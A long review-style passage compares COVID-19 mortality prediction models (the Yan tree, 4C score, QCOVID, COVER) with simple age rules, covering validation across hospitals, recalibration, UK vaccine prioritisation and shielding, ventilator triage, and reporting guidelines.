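Makhija and colleagues tested the tree on patients at two COVID-19 hospitals in New Delhi between July and October 2020. The Wuhan counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

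| | Wuhan test patients | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 110 | 120 |
| Deaths | 13 | 25 |
| Deaths the tree predicted | 13 (100%) | 22 (88%) |
| Survivors it predicted would die | 3 (3%) | 33 (35%) |
| Share of predicted deaths that occurred | 81% | 40% |

The tree still caught most deaths in New Delhi but raised many more false alarms. It wrongly predicted death for 20 of the 30 severely ill patients who recovered, but for only 2 of the 23 mildly ill patients. This suggests it was partly detecting severe illness, which a doctor can usually see without it. It was much less accurate at predicting which severely ill patients would die.

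Even this test covered only 120 (14%) of the 841 patients on record, because the others lacked results for at least one of the three blood tests. The LDH results also needed converting, because laboratories use two kinds of kit. One has a normal range of about 135 to 250 units per liter and the other 240 to 480. Yan and colleagues probably used the first and the Delhi hospitals used the second. Without conversion, the model would predict death for a healthy person with a reading of 400 on the second kit. Reeve and Twomey had already raised this problem in one of several replies the journal published.

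Two other replies concerned tests of the tree on new patients. According to Makhija and colleagues, a Dutch team led by Quanjel found that it predicted severity well but not death, roughly the reverse of the Indian result. The other reply, published in 2021, was titled *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model*. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, by a different group, instead describes a new model that combines the three blood tests with age and sex. Its AUC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it, but only 0.60 in one of the groups used to test it.

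Makhija and colleagues suggest that a gene variant linked to LDH levels might explain some of the inconsistency, because it is more common in some regions than others. The evidence for this is weak. The variant's frequency is 0.13 in East Asians, 0.21 in South Asians and 0.48 in Europeans, so if this were the cause, the tree should have worked nearly as well in Delhi as in Wuhan. Differences in when doctors took the blood, which patients they tested and which kit they used are simpler explanations.

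### Eight models in 18 countries

Tests in single hospitals cannot show how much a model's accuracy varies from place to place. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) gathered the individual records of about 47,000 hospital patients from 18 countries, including the 411 from London. They divided the patients into 27 groups, each a hospital, a country or a regional dataset, and tested each of eight models in every group that had the necessary inputs. They averaged the results and estimated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a model's result in a new place would probably fall.

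The four best models all include age:

| | 4C score | Wang clinical model | Xie model | Hu model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Eight | Age, high blood pressure, heart disease | Age, LDH, lymphocytes, oxygen | Age, C-reactive protein, D-dimer, lymphocytes |
| Groups tested | 6 | 24 | 9 | 16 |
| AUC in its makers' own validation | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Average AUC | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
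| Range expected in a new place | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.41 to 0.92 |
| Observed deaths divided by predicted | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Range expected in a new place | 0.21 to 2.39 | 0.23 to 1.89 | 0.21 to 4.28 | 0.15 to 2.48 |
| Calibration slope | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

De Jong and colleagues considered the 4C score and the Wang clinical model the most promising because they ranked patients best on average. The 4C score was also the most consistent, and it was the only one of the four models that performed as well as its developers had reported. The Hu model could be no better than guessing in some places.

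The predicted number of deaths was much less reliable. On average, 29% fewer patients died than the 4C score predicted, and in a new hospital the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the prediction to more than twice the prediction. The Xie model had the best average ratio of actual to predicted deaths, close to 1, because its errors in different places canceled out. Its low calibration slope also means it overestimated the risk for the sickest patients and underestimated it for the healthiest.

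Calibration failed so widely because death rates differed between hospitals. In five of the groups, the average age was between 56 and 60, but the death rate was 4% in a Brazilian hospital, 12% at both the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and King's College Hospital in London, 46% in Mexico and 47% at Tongji. An age-only model would predict roughly the same death rate in all five. Even within the Netherlands, 20% of patients died in one group and 40% in another. Some of this variation must reflect which patients the hospitals admitted, and some how well they could treat them. An age-only model includes neither factor.

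The comparison between models is not entirely fair because no dataset contained the inputs for every model, so each was scored on different patients. To correct for this, de Jong and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for differences between countries. The 4C score still came first, and a second, laboratory-based model by Wang and colleagues came last. Discrimination was best in Israel, which had only 25 patients, and worst in Mexico, which supplied 60% of the patients and 79% of the deaths.

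The study has no age-only benchmark. The closest is the Wang clinical model, which adds only two common diagnoses to age. One of these, heart disease, did not improve prediction beyond age in the Dutch hospital data of Chatterjee and colleagues. The Wang model's average AUC of 0.77 is therefore probably close to what age alone would achieve. The 4C score's lead of 0.03 is plausible for a score that includes oxygen and kidney function on arrival, but it comes from comparing six groups with 24.

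### A score made from influenza patients

Many of the first COVID-19 models used only a few hundred patients because there were few deaths to learn from early in the pandemic. Williams and colleagues instead built their COVER scores on people with influenza or flu-like symptoms and saved all the COVID-19 data for testing. The development data were American insurance claims from 2.08 million patients seen before 2020, of whom 11,407 died within 30 days.

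They began with 31,917 yes-or-no facts about past diagnoses and drugs and ran a lasso regression on a sample of 150,000 patients. Clinicians then grouped the useful facts into seven diseases: cancer, chronic obstructive lung disease, diabetes, heart disease, high blood pressure, high blood fats and kidney disease. The researchers refitted the regression with these seven plus age group and sex, multiplied the weights by ten and rounded them to whole points. The total converts to a probability:

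risk = 1/(1 + e^((93 − score)/10))

A woman of 63 with diabetes and heart disease scores 47 for death, which gives a risk of about 1%.

In the influenza patients, age and sex alone predicted death with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.896 for the COVER score and 0.926 for a model with 205 predictors. The seven diseases in COVER therefore did not improve on age and sex, perhaps because rounding the weights lost more accuracy than the diagnoses added. The diseases did help slightly in predicting hospital admission with pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.840 for COVER and 0.818 for age and sex.

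The score for death then transferred to COVID-19 with no refitting:

| COVID-19 patients | Number | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, insurance claims | 1,985 | 43 | 0.898 |
| Spain, general practices and hospitals | 37,950 | 406 | 0.895 |
| Columbia University medical center, New York | 2,731 | 335 | 0.820 |
| US veterans | 1,446 | 43 | 0.717 |

The AUC was highest in the two groups that included many people with mild infections. The New York patients were mostly in hospital or an emergency room. Most of the veterans were men with several diseases, so the score had fewer differences to tell them apart by. In the much larger veterans' registry that Campbell and colleagues studied, age alone had an AUC of 0.78, which is within COVER's margin of error (0.64 to 0.79).

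A score trained on influenza data can rank COVID-19 patients by risk because both diseases kill mainly the old and the already ill. But influenza data don't show how often COVID-19 kills, so the score's estimates can be too high or too low. It often underestimated the risk in New York and slightly overestimated it for the oldest patients in Spain. Williams and colleagues advise checking the score locally and recalibrating it before use, and note that the age and sex model may be enough where doctors cannot see a patient's medical history.

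### Why short models travel better

A model with few, common inputs is more likely to produce a prediction. Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, reviewed 41 published models and could run only eight at their Chicago hospital. They did not fill in missing values, since a doctor at the bedside could not. On average, the models gave no prediction for 27% of patients because a laboratory result was missing. LDH was missing for 17% of the earlier patients and 28% of the later ones. In the international data, the Wang clinical model could be run in 24 of the 27 groups and the 4C score in only six. Poorer health systems are likely to have the most missing data, and Makhija and colleagues point out that sorting patients by risk would be most useful there.

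Age also means the same thing everywhere. Laboratories use different kits, doctors order tests for different patients, and hospitals vary in how they record a diagnosis such as heart disease. Each extra input is therefore another possible source of error when a model is used in a new hospital.

Overfitting is the third reason. Wang and colleagues built both models from the same group of about 296 Wuhan patients. The clinical model, with three inputs, had an average AUC of 0.77 abroad, while the laboratory model, with eight, fell below 0.70. However, de Jong and colleagues could test the laboratory model in only three groups.

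However, the number of inputs alone is a poor guide to how well a model will work in a new hospital. The Yan tree has three inputs and did badly in London, while the 4C score has eight and did best internationally. Knight and colleagues fitted the 4C score to tens of thousands of patients from 260 hospitals, which averaged out many local peculiarities, whereas Hu and colleagues had 183 patients from one hospital. In Chicago, the best outside model had three inputs and an AUC of 0.89, and one with ten inputs matched the hospital's own model at 0.84. Only 21 of the 207 test patients died, too few for Galanter and colleagues to separate these models reliably. A model probably works well in new hospitals if it includes age, uses measurements that every hospital takes in the same way, and was developed on many patients from many places.

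### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration corrects a published model using local outcomes, usually by changing two numbers. If r is the model's original risk and r′ the corrected one, then

ln(r′/(1 − r′)) = a + b × ln(r/(1 − r))

The intercept a moves everyone's predicted risk up or down, and the slope b stretches or shrinks the differences between patients. Suppose a hospital finds that b is 0.5, as it was on average for the Wang clinical model, and that a is −0.7. One patient's predicted risk falls from 60% to 38%, and another's rises from 10% to 14%. If doctors gave a scarce treatment to everyone above 50%, the first patient would no longer receive it.

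Rescaling a model's log-odds is a simple way to correct the most common fault in these models, and it works best when the error is similar everywhere. The calibration slope of the Wang clinical model was expected to lie between 0.34 and 0.66 in a new hospital, so a hospital with no data of its own could sensibly halve the differences in log-odds that the model predicts between patients. The Hu model's slope could be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.98, which gives a new hospital almost no guidance on how much to rescale.

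Recalibrating a model requires enough local deaths to estimate the odds of death precisely. In the Egyptian group, 9 of 45 patients died, so the estimated odds could be off by a factor of about two in either direction through chance alone. In the largest Dutch group, where about 1,000 of 5,100 patients died, the margin is about 7%.

De Jong and colleagues used patients admitted up to April 2021, mostly before vaccination. They warn that even a model that was well calibrated then may be wrong now because treatments, variants and immunity have changed. They recommend using hospital registries to update models continually.

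Recalibration cannot raise a model's AUC, so the Yan tree's AUC in London would still be 0.58. It also cannot supply a missing test result or correct a fault in one input, such as LDH readings from a different kit, because the recalibration intercept and slope adjust only the total score. Correcting the LDH fault requires converting the readings or re-estimating the weight for LDH, which takes more data.

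Well-calibrated risk predictions are not enough to decide who should be treated. De Jong and colleagues note that the patients most likely to die are not necessarily those who would benefit most from intensive care. To identify the patients who would benefit most, a model would have to predict each patient's risk both with and without intensive care, and none of the eight models does that.

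## Use in vaccination, shielding and hospital care

Health services had to act on predicted risk long before researchers had tested most of the models. The United Kingdom faced its largest decision based on predicted risk in December 2020, when it had two vaccines but far fewer doses than people who needed them.

### Vaccinating the oldest first

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) is an independent expert group that advises the British government. In JCVI's *Advice on priority groups for COVID-19 vaccination* (2020), the committee made preventing deaths and protecting health and care staff the first aims of the program. It put people in this order:

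1. Residents of care homes for older adults, and their carers
2. Everyone aged 80 or over, and frontline health and social care workers
3. Everyone aged 75 or over
4. Everyone aged 70 or over, and younger adults whom doctors consider "clinically extremely vulnerable", such as people with severely weakened immunity
5. Everyone aged 65 or over
6. People aged 16 to 64 with a condition that raises their risk, such as diabetes or heart disease
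7. Everyone aged 60 or over, then 55 or over, then 50 or over (groups 7 to 9)

The vaccination order follows the number of people the health service would have to vaccinate to prevent one death. Clift and colleagues counted deaths in English practices during the first wave. Based on their counts, if everyone had received a perfect vaccine just before the wave, preventing one death would have taken about 140 vaccinations among people aged 80 or over, 670 among people in their seventies, 1,600 among people in their sixties and 14,000 among adults under 60.

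JCVI also chose age because a program based on it is easier to run, so more people get vaccinated. Diseases become more common with age, so inviting people by age reaches many of those with risk factors without a search of their records. JCVI put younger adults with an underlying disease sixth in the priority order because most of them faced a lower absolute risk than people over 65. The exception was the clinically extremely vulnerable, whose risk in the first wave was about the same as that of people aged 70 to 74. JCVI thought the data probably understated their risk because many of them had been staying at home.

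JCVI estimated that the nine groups covered around 99% of preventable deaths. The groups contained about 32 million people, or roughly three in five British adults, which makes the figure less remarkable. This coverage still explains why the committee saw little to gain from ranking teachers or bus drivers separately, since most of those likely to die would qualify anyway through age or illness.

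The committee also left ethnicity out of the order, although it accepted that some Black and Asian groups had higher death rates. It expected that prioritising people with underlying diseases would help these groups, and it asked health services to tailor their campaigns to them.

Whether finer targeting would have saved more lives depends partly on how well a vaccine stops people from passing on the virus. *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that vaccinating people over 60 first minimized deaths in most scenarios, while starting with adults aged 20 to 49 minimized infections. *Vaccine rollout strategies* (Mulberry, Tupper and colleagues, 2021) modeled a Canadian rollout of vaccines that also block infection, and found that vaccinating essential workers early could prevent more deaths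 than vaccinating strictly from oldest to youngest. In December 2020, JCVI had no good data on whether vaccines reduced transmission, so it planned only for direct protection.

JCVI kept the age order when it considered adults under 50 two months later. According to *JCVI issues interim advice on Phase 2 of COVID-19 vaccination programme rollout*, modeling indicated that the speed of the rollout mattered most for preventing severe illness. A more precise order that slowed the program could therefore have led to more deaths. All this evidence comes from simulations, since no country randomly assigned regions to different orders.

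### Age limits in 2025 and 2026

Britain has narrowed eligibility for COVID-19 vaccination as the risk of severe disease has fallen. The UK Health Security Agency's (UKHSA) *Who's eligible for the 2025 COVID-19 vaccine or autumn booster* (2025) describes the largest cut, which removed people aged 65 to 74 and most people in clinical risk groups. UKHSA's *Who's eligible for the 2026 COVID-19 vaccine or autumn booster* (2026) repeats the narrower limits. In October 2026 the government kept them for spring 2027 (DHSC, *Government accepts advice on spring 2027 COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2026). JCVI has advised a minimum age of 80 from autumn 2027.

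| Season | Offered in the UK | Approved in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 65 and over; anyone from 6 months in a clinical risk group | Broad access by age |
| Autumn 2025 and 2026 | 75 and over; care home residents; immunosuppressed people from 6 months | 65 and over; younger people with a condition that raises their risk |
| Autumn 2027 | 80 and over (advised); care home residents; immunosuppressed people from 6 months | Not yet decided |

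The British age limit is based on value for money. JCVI (2025) assumed that a dose and its delivery together cost £25. British health economists usually accept a cost of £20,000 for a year of healthy life, so a £25 dose has to yield at least 0.00125 of a year, or about 11 hours. An 80-year-old has less than twice the risk of a 75-year-old and fewer years left to lose, so a modest fall in overall risk is enough to raise the limit by five years. *Covid booster eligibility age to rise to 80 from 2027/28, JCVI recommends*, in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reports that 2025 had only one wave, in October, which was smaller than earlier ones.

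A richer model might help people below the age limit of 75. In 2025, JCVI accepted that it needed newer data to tell whether any people under 75 with particular diseases were at similar risk to those above the limit, and a year later it still wanted more work on people with several diseases. For autumn 2024, JCVI had calculated that vaccination was probably good value for everyone aged 70 or over, but at 65 to 69 only for those with a risk condition. The program did not use this finer rule and offered vaccination to everyone aged 65 or over.

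In August 2025 American regulators began basing vaccine eligibility on a mix of age and disease, according to the law firm Manatt's *FDA Narrows COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals and Ends EUAs* (2025). Washington Examiner's *FDA approves new COVID-19 vaccines for seniors* reports similar limits for 2026–27. A 60-year-old with diabetes qualifies in the United States but not in Britain. Neither country uses a personal risk score to decide who qualifies. Official American advice on using the vaccines is less settled. In September 2025 a federal advisory panel left the decision to individuals, according to HHS's *ACIP Recommends COVID-19 Immunization Based on Individual Decision-making* (2025). ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* reports that a court later halted the panel. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept its July 2025 recommendations for 2026–27, citing legal uncertainty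 (NCPA's *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccines for this respiratory season* (2026)).

### Shielding with QCOVID

Britain used a complex model, QCovid, for shielding, but officials first chose people by diagnosis, using a list of serious conditions. That method ignored demographic factors and combinations of diseases, according to DHSC and NHS Digital's *QCovid algorithm* (2022), an official record of the tool. *Rationale for the shielding policy for clinically vulnerable people in the UK* states that there was no evidence shielding would work when the policy began in March 2020.

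NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* describes how the health service's data agency used QCOVID in February 2021 to score people who might be at high risk but were not on the shielding list. The agency gathered the model's inputs from seven national datasets. The Chief Medical Officer and senior doctors set two thresholds: either an absolute risk of catching and dying of COVID-19 of 0.5%, or a risk ten times that of a person of the same age and sex with no other risk factors.

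The government announced that 1.7 million people would join the list, a figure that Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* also gives. The number actually added was nearer 1.5 million. The Office for National Statistics gives that figure and says it brought the total from 2.2 million to 3.7 million. Pulse published a breakdown by age from data of 22 February:

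| Age | People QCOVID added | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 72,000 | 5% |
| 30–39 | 202,000 | 13% |
| 40–69 | 577,000 | 38% |
| 70 and over | 683,000 | 45% |

The people aged 70 or over already qualified for a vaccine because of their age. QCOVID changed vaccine priority only for the younger people, about 850,000 of them, though the government estimated 820,000. The change in shielding advice was also brief, since everyone on the list could stop shielding on 1 April, about six weeks after the announcement.

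An age rule would have missed some people at high risk. Clift and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old Black African man with type 2 diabetes. His diabetes put him in JCVI's group 6, but his relative risk of nearly 11 would have moved him up to group 4.

The second threshold also selected people at very low absolute risk. By Clift and colleagues' figures, a white woman of 30 without risk factors had about a 0.0004% chance of catching and dying of COVID-19 in the first wave. A woman of the same age at ten times that risk would have had a 0.004% chance, or 1 in 25,000. That was one-sixteenth of the average risk for people in their sixties, yet the rule put her ahead of everyone aged 65 to 69 in the vaccine order. Some of the 274,000 people under 40 whom QCOVID added had much higher risks, but at those ages few can have reached 0.5%. A relative threshold selects people at much higher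 risk than others their age, which is a different aim from preventing the most deaths.

### Missing data and wrong flags

NHS Digital filled gaps in national records with cautious assumptions. It assumed a BMI of 31, just inside the obese range, for anyone with no recorded weight. It used the highest-risk group for missing ethnicity and an average level of deprivation for a missing postcode. Pulse reported that about 430,000 people had at least one assumed value, which is at most 28% of those added.

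NHS Digital told the magazine that a single default was very unlikely to put someone over the threshold. That is plausible for a healthy person but less so for someone already close to the threshold. If QCOVID's weight for Black ethnicity is similar to the hazard ratio of 1.48 in the first OpenSAFELY study, a white person with no recorded ethnicity and a true relative risk of 7 would score above 10.

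Coding errors caused more obvious mistakes. Some women who had once had gestational diabetes, which occurs in pregnancy and can disappear after the birth, had ordinary diabetes listed on their records. As a result, some healthy young women received letters advising them to shield. GPs could take them off the shielding list if their weight was within set limits and a recent blood sugar test was satisfactory, and the women kept their earlier place for vaccination. GPs also had to review some patients with Down's syndrome after a separate coding problem.

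One GP told Pulse that the reviews had taken many hours without resolving every case, and that patients were calling to ask why they were in a priority group. Another called QCOVID a great concept but complained that the central lists were again inaccurate and created work for practices.

People whom QCOVID wrongly flagged as high risk came to little harm, because they got a vaccine a few weeks early and could ignore the advice to stay at home. Failing to flag someone at high risk could be fatal, so it made sense to overestimate risk when data were missing.

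### Whether shielding saved lives

In *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020*, Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) used the records of 24 million English patients to model how the virus spread. They compared the actual epidemic with a simulated one in which shielding people had as many social contacts as others of their age. They estimate that the policy directly prevented 2,300 to 3,500 deaths among shielding people up to 1 December 2020. This was 23% of the deaths expected in that group without the policy, or about one death prevented for every 640 to 980 people on the shielding list. Including deaths prevented among everyone else, they estimate a total of 3,700 to 5,500.

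These estimates are uncertain. The researchers took contact rates from a survey and treated respondents who considered themselves at high risk as shielding. This group was 7.9% of respondents, although only about 4% of the population was on the shielding list. The fitted model also gives about 27,000 deaths in total, compared with 41,000 estimated from health records, so it may understate the lives saved.

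The study ends before QCOVID was in use, so it measures the effects of a policy that chose people by diagnosis. The people QCOVID added, at least those who qualified only by relative risk, would probably have benefited less on average. Even perfect shielding through a wave like the first would have saved only one life for every 25,000 women like the 30-year-old above.

Age might have been a better basis for a larger shielding program. Jani, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations*, studied 1.3 million people in the west of Scotland. Doctors had advised 2% of them to shield and classed another 27% as at moderate risk. The moderate-risk group accounted for more deaths because it was much larger, and the researchers concluded that an effective program would have needed much wider criteria, such as old age. Asking over a quarter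 of the population to stay at home would also have isolated far more people and required far more support.

### Ranking patients for ventilators

A high predicted risk gives a person priority for vaccination, but it can lower their priority for a ventilator during a shortage, because hospitals want to use ventilators for patients who are likely to survive. Cautious defaults for missing data, like those in QCOVID, would then be dangerous, since they would make a patient with an incomplete record look less likely to survive.

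Many American crisis plans ranked patients with SOFA, which scores the failure of each of six organ systems, including the lungs, kidneys and circulation, from 0 to 4. White and Lo (2020) proposed an influential version in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. A patient gets one priority point for a SOFA score under 6, two for 6 to 8, three for 9 to 11 and four for 12 or more. Serious chronic illness adds points, and patients with the fewest points come first. If patients tie, the younger age group gets priority.

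SOFA bands are a poor fit for COVID-19 because the disease often damages the lungs before other organs. Lung failure alone adds at most four SOFA points, so many patients who need a ventilator could fall into the same band, and the tie-breaker would then decide between them.

Age also predicted death better than SOFA among 2,648 adults whom a health system in the northeastern United States admitted with COVID-19 over four months of 2020. The AUC was 0.795 for age and 0.679 for SOFA. SOFA did better among 75,601 patients in American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015, with an AUC of 0.735 against 0.628 for age. Some of this contrast may come from comparing all hospital patients with intensive care patients, but the virus seems to matter too. In *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score*, Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that age still did better than SOFA among 675 patients with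 COVID-19 pneumonia who needed a ventilator, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.59.

The study of ventilated patients is the most relevant, because a triage team would have to rank patients like these. In that study, neither age nor SOFA was accurate enough to justify refusing someone a ventilator on that basis alone. The two also carry different information, so replacing SOFA with age would lose some that is useful. If they were independent among the 2,648 hospital patients, the Pythagorean rule would give a combined AUC of about 0.83.

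In the northeastern group, both measures predicted death about as well for Black patients as for white patients. SOFA could still be unfair, because a score can rank patients equally well within each race while overstating the risk for one of them. A triage team that ranks everyone on one list needs the score to be calibrated for both.

No controlled study appears to have compared survival under SOFA-based triage with survival under any other rule. A score already in use would be hard to evaluate because its use affects who dies.

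### The case for and against using age

Supporters of using age to set priorities for care point out that staff know a patient's age immediately and cannot adjust it to favor anyone. Some also argue that giving younger people priority is fair because they have had less chance to live, which philosophers call the fair innings argument. Saving a 40-year-old also usually saves more years of life than saving an 80-year-old. In March 2020 the Italian society of intensive care doctors accepted that hospitals might have to set an age limit for intensive care.

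Opponents reply that a group average is a poor reason to refuse someone treatment. A fit 78-year-old may be more likely to survive than a 60-year-old with severe heart failure. Many also reject the idea that an old person's remaining years count for less, whatever the odds of survival. If a rule uses age only to estimate survival, better evidence, such as frailty or the state of the lungs, should be able to override it. But better prediction cannot settle the disagreement if the rule uses age to decide who deserves to live longer.

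In the United States, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars programs that receive federal money from excluding people because of their age, unless the age distinction is necessary to a program's normal operation or to a legal objective. In April 2020 Alabama agreed to stop using an old ventilator plan after the civil rights office of the federal health department objected to it. The office was mainly concerned about how the plan treated people with intellectual disabilities, but it also worried that hospitals could read the plan as allowing age cutoffs without assessing each patient.

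Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Vaccinating people in order of age fits that defense well, because the risk of death varies with age by a factor of hundreds. An age limit for ventilators fits it less well, because the difference in survival is smaller and doctors can examine the patient. The Act has no such general defense for direct race discrimination, although it allows some measures to help disadvantaged groups. A model that includes ethnicity, as QCOVID does, therefore raises legal questions that an age limit avoids.

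Using frailty instead of age can also discriminate, in this case against disabled people. In March 2020 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) amended its advice on intensive care within days of publishing it, after disability groups objected. It told doctors not to use the Clinical Frailty Scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities such as cerebral palsy. Someone who has always needed help with dressing scores as frail, but that need may have little bearing on their chance of surviving pneumonia.

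### Risk of death and benefit from treatment

The benefit of a treatment is the difference between two risks:

benefit = risk without treatment − risk with treatment = r × (1 − RR)

The risk ratio is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. If it is the same for everyone, the patients at highest risk without treatment benefit most, so ranking by risk is the right method. This is roughly the reasoning behind vaccinating the oldest first. If the risk ratio varies between patients, ranking by risk may not put those who benefit most first.

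In 2020, the British RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 2,104 hospital patients to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 to usual care, and counted deaths within 28 days.

| Support when the trial began | Died with usual care | Died with dexamethasone | Risk ratio, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% | 0.64 |
| Oxygen, no ventilator | 26.2% | 23.3% | 0.82 |
| Neither | 14.0% | 17.8% | 1.19 |

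Dexamethasone prevented about 12 deaths per 100 patients on ventilators and 3 per 100 on oxygen. Among patients who needed neither, more died with the drug, though chance could explain the difference. Dexamethasone suppresses the immune response, which probably helps once inflammation is damaging the lungs but not while the body is still fighting the virus.

Age would have been a bad guide to who should get the drug. Patients on ventilators were on average about ten years younger than those who needed no oxygen, so giving scarce doses to the oldest patients would have used up many doses on people the drug did not help.

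The 4C score would have done better because it includes oxygen saturation, but it combines that with other factors into a single total. In the earlier example, an 82-year-old woman with normal readings and a 45-year-old man with low oxygen got the same score, which meant a risk of death of about 13%. Applying the trial's ratios to that risk suggests that dexamethasone would lower the man's by about 2.3 percentage points and, if the harm is real, raise the woman's by about 2.5. No risk score improves on checking whether the patient needs oxygen, which is all the doctor needs to know for this decision.

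How much a patient gains from a ventilator depends on their risk of dying with and without one, but the risk without one is largely guesswork because nobody can randomly refuse ventilators to patients. A patient who has a 60% chance of dying on a ventilator but would almost certainly die without one gains far more than a patient who has a 10% chance of dying either way. A rule that favors patients with the best odds of survival would give the ventilator to the second patient.

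### What a complex model costs

QCOVID's equation costs almost nothing to run, but the tool's official record shows that putting it into use took a lot of work. Oxford developed the model, and three companies worked on the software, design and user research. NHS Digital had to register its use as a medical device, keep a log of possible hazards and write guidance for doctors. It also had to define how each of the model's inputs appeared in seven datasets, and the trouble with gestational diabetes arose at that step.

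The model also had to be updated. The developers added vaccination status and fitted separate equations for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and the tool used the current infection rate. Its estimates of absolute risk still came from a period before newer variants, so the department advised using it mainly as a guide to relative risk. By April 2022, no further updates were planned. Age limits also need revision, as the British changes from 65 to 75 and probably 80 show, but a committee can do this by changing one number.

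Defenders of complex models can reply that a program that runs automatically on existing records takes little work per patient. Nobody had to type in the details of the 1.5 million people whom QCOVID added to the shielding list. Doctors completed only 2,180 assessments with the manual version in the first three months of 2022, about 24 a day, although shielding had ended by then and there was less reason to use it. In a health service with good national records, automation removes most of the work that makes a long list of inputs impractical at the bedside.

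The reply is right about computing but leaves out the work of dealing with mistakes and explaining results. If one in ten of the people QCOVID added to the shielding list had spoken to their GP's practice for ten minutes, the calls would have taken about 25,000 hours. Patients can check an age limit themselves, but someone placed in the top 2% of risk by a weighted sum of ethnicity, weight, postcode and past illness may reasonably ask which fact was responsible, and the GP then has to find out whether it was a real diagnosis or a default value.

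Automation is also less helpful in hospitals, where the most useful inputs are new measurements and where laboratory results are often missing, as Galanter and colleagues found. An automatic score can estimate the missing values, but its accuracy for patients without those results then depends on the inputs that are always present, mainly age.

### What reporting guidelines require

Two recent guidelines cover prediction models of every kind, from regression to neural networks. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report. PROBAST+AI (2025) gives reviewers 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its testing, which they use to judge its quality and risk of bias.

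Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should refer to existing models when they explain why a new one is needed. They should also state how they measured performance, including calibration and usefulness for decisions, and how they made any comparisons between models. Neither guideline requires a comparison with an age-only model. A study could therefore follow both and still not show how much 60 inputs improve predictions over age alone, and none of the four large machine-learning studies of COVID-19 described earlier showed this.

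One reason not to name a single baseline is that the right one depends on what is being predicted. Age is the obvious choice for death from COVID-19 and oxygen saturation for deterioration in hospital, but neither would suit a model of ovarian cancer. A general rule to report the best single predictor on the same patients would cover all three with almost no extra work.

TRIPOD+AI addresses the problem that arose when QCOVID was used. Under the guideline, researchers should describe how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs and what expertise users need. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI also check whether the patients and data match the setting in which doctors would use the model. Neither guideline measures whether using a model improves health, which takes a different kind of study.

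### Why trials are rare

A trial could test directly whether using a risk model reduces deaths by randomly assigning hospitals or regions to use the model or continue without it. No such trial appears to exist for QCOVID, the 4C score or any of the other COVID-19 models described here. The evidence that they help patients therefore comes from their accuracy and from estimates of net benefit, which assume that doctors act on the predictions and that the treatment works equally well for everyone the model selects.

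A trial against a simple rule would have to be enormous. With the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups. Suppose that 30% of hospital patients die under an age rule. A complex model identifies one more death in advance per 100 patients, and treatment prevents a fifth of those deaths. The death rate falls from 30% to 29.8%, and the trial would need about 820,000 patients in each group. RECOVERY needed 6,425 in all to show that dexamethasone worked. Randomizing whole hospitals would raise the number further, because patients in the same hospital have similar outcomes.

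Testing a model against usual care could be more practical if doctors currently use no consistent rule and the model changes many decisions. Detecting a drop in the death rate from 30% to 28% would take about 8,100 patients per group, before allowing for differences between hospitals. But a successful trial would show only that using some rule helps, and an age rule might have done as well.

Health services can learn something about a model's effects without a trial if they introduce it in stages. NHS Digital ran QCOVID across all of England in February 2021, so there was no region without it for comparison. The fixed thresholds allow a different comparison, because people just above a relative risk of 10 joined the shielding list and people just below it did not, although they were almost equally likely to die. Comparing the two groups' later infections, vaccinations and deaths would estimate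 the effect of being on the list. Deaths at that level of risk were so rare, however, that the comparison would probably work only for infections and vaccination dates.
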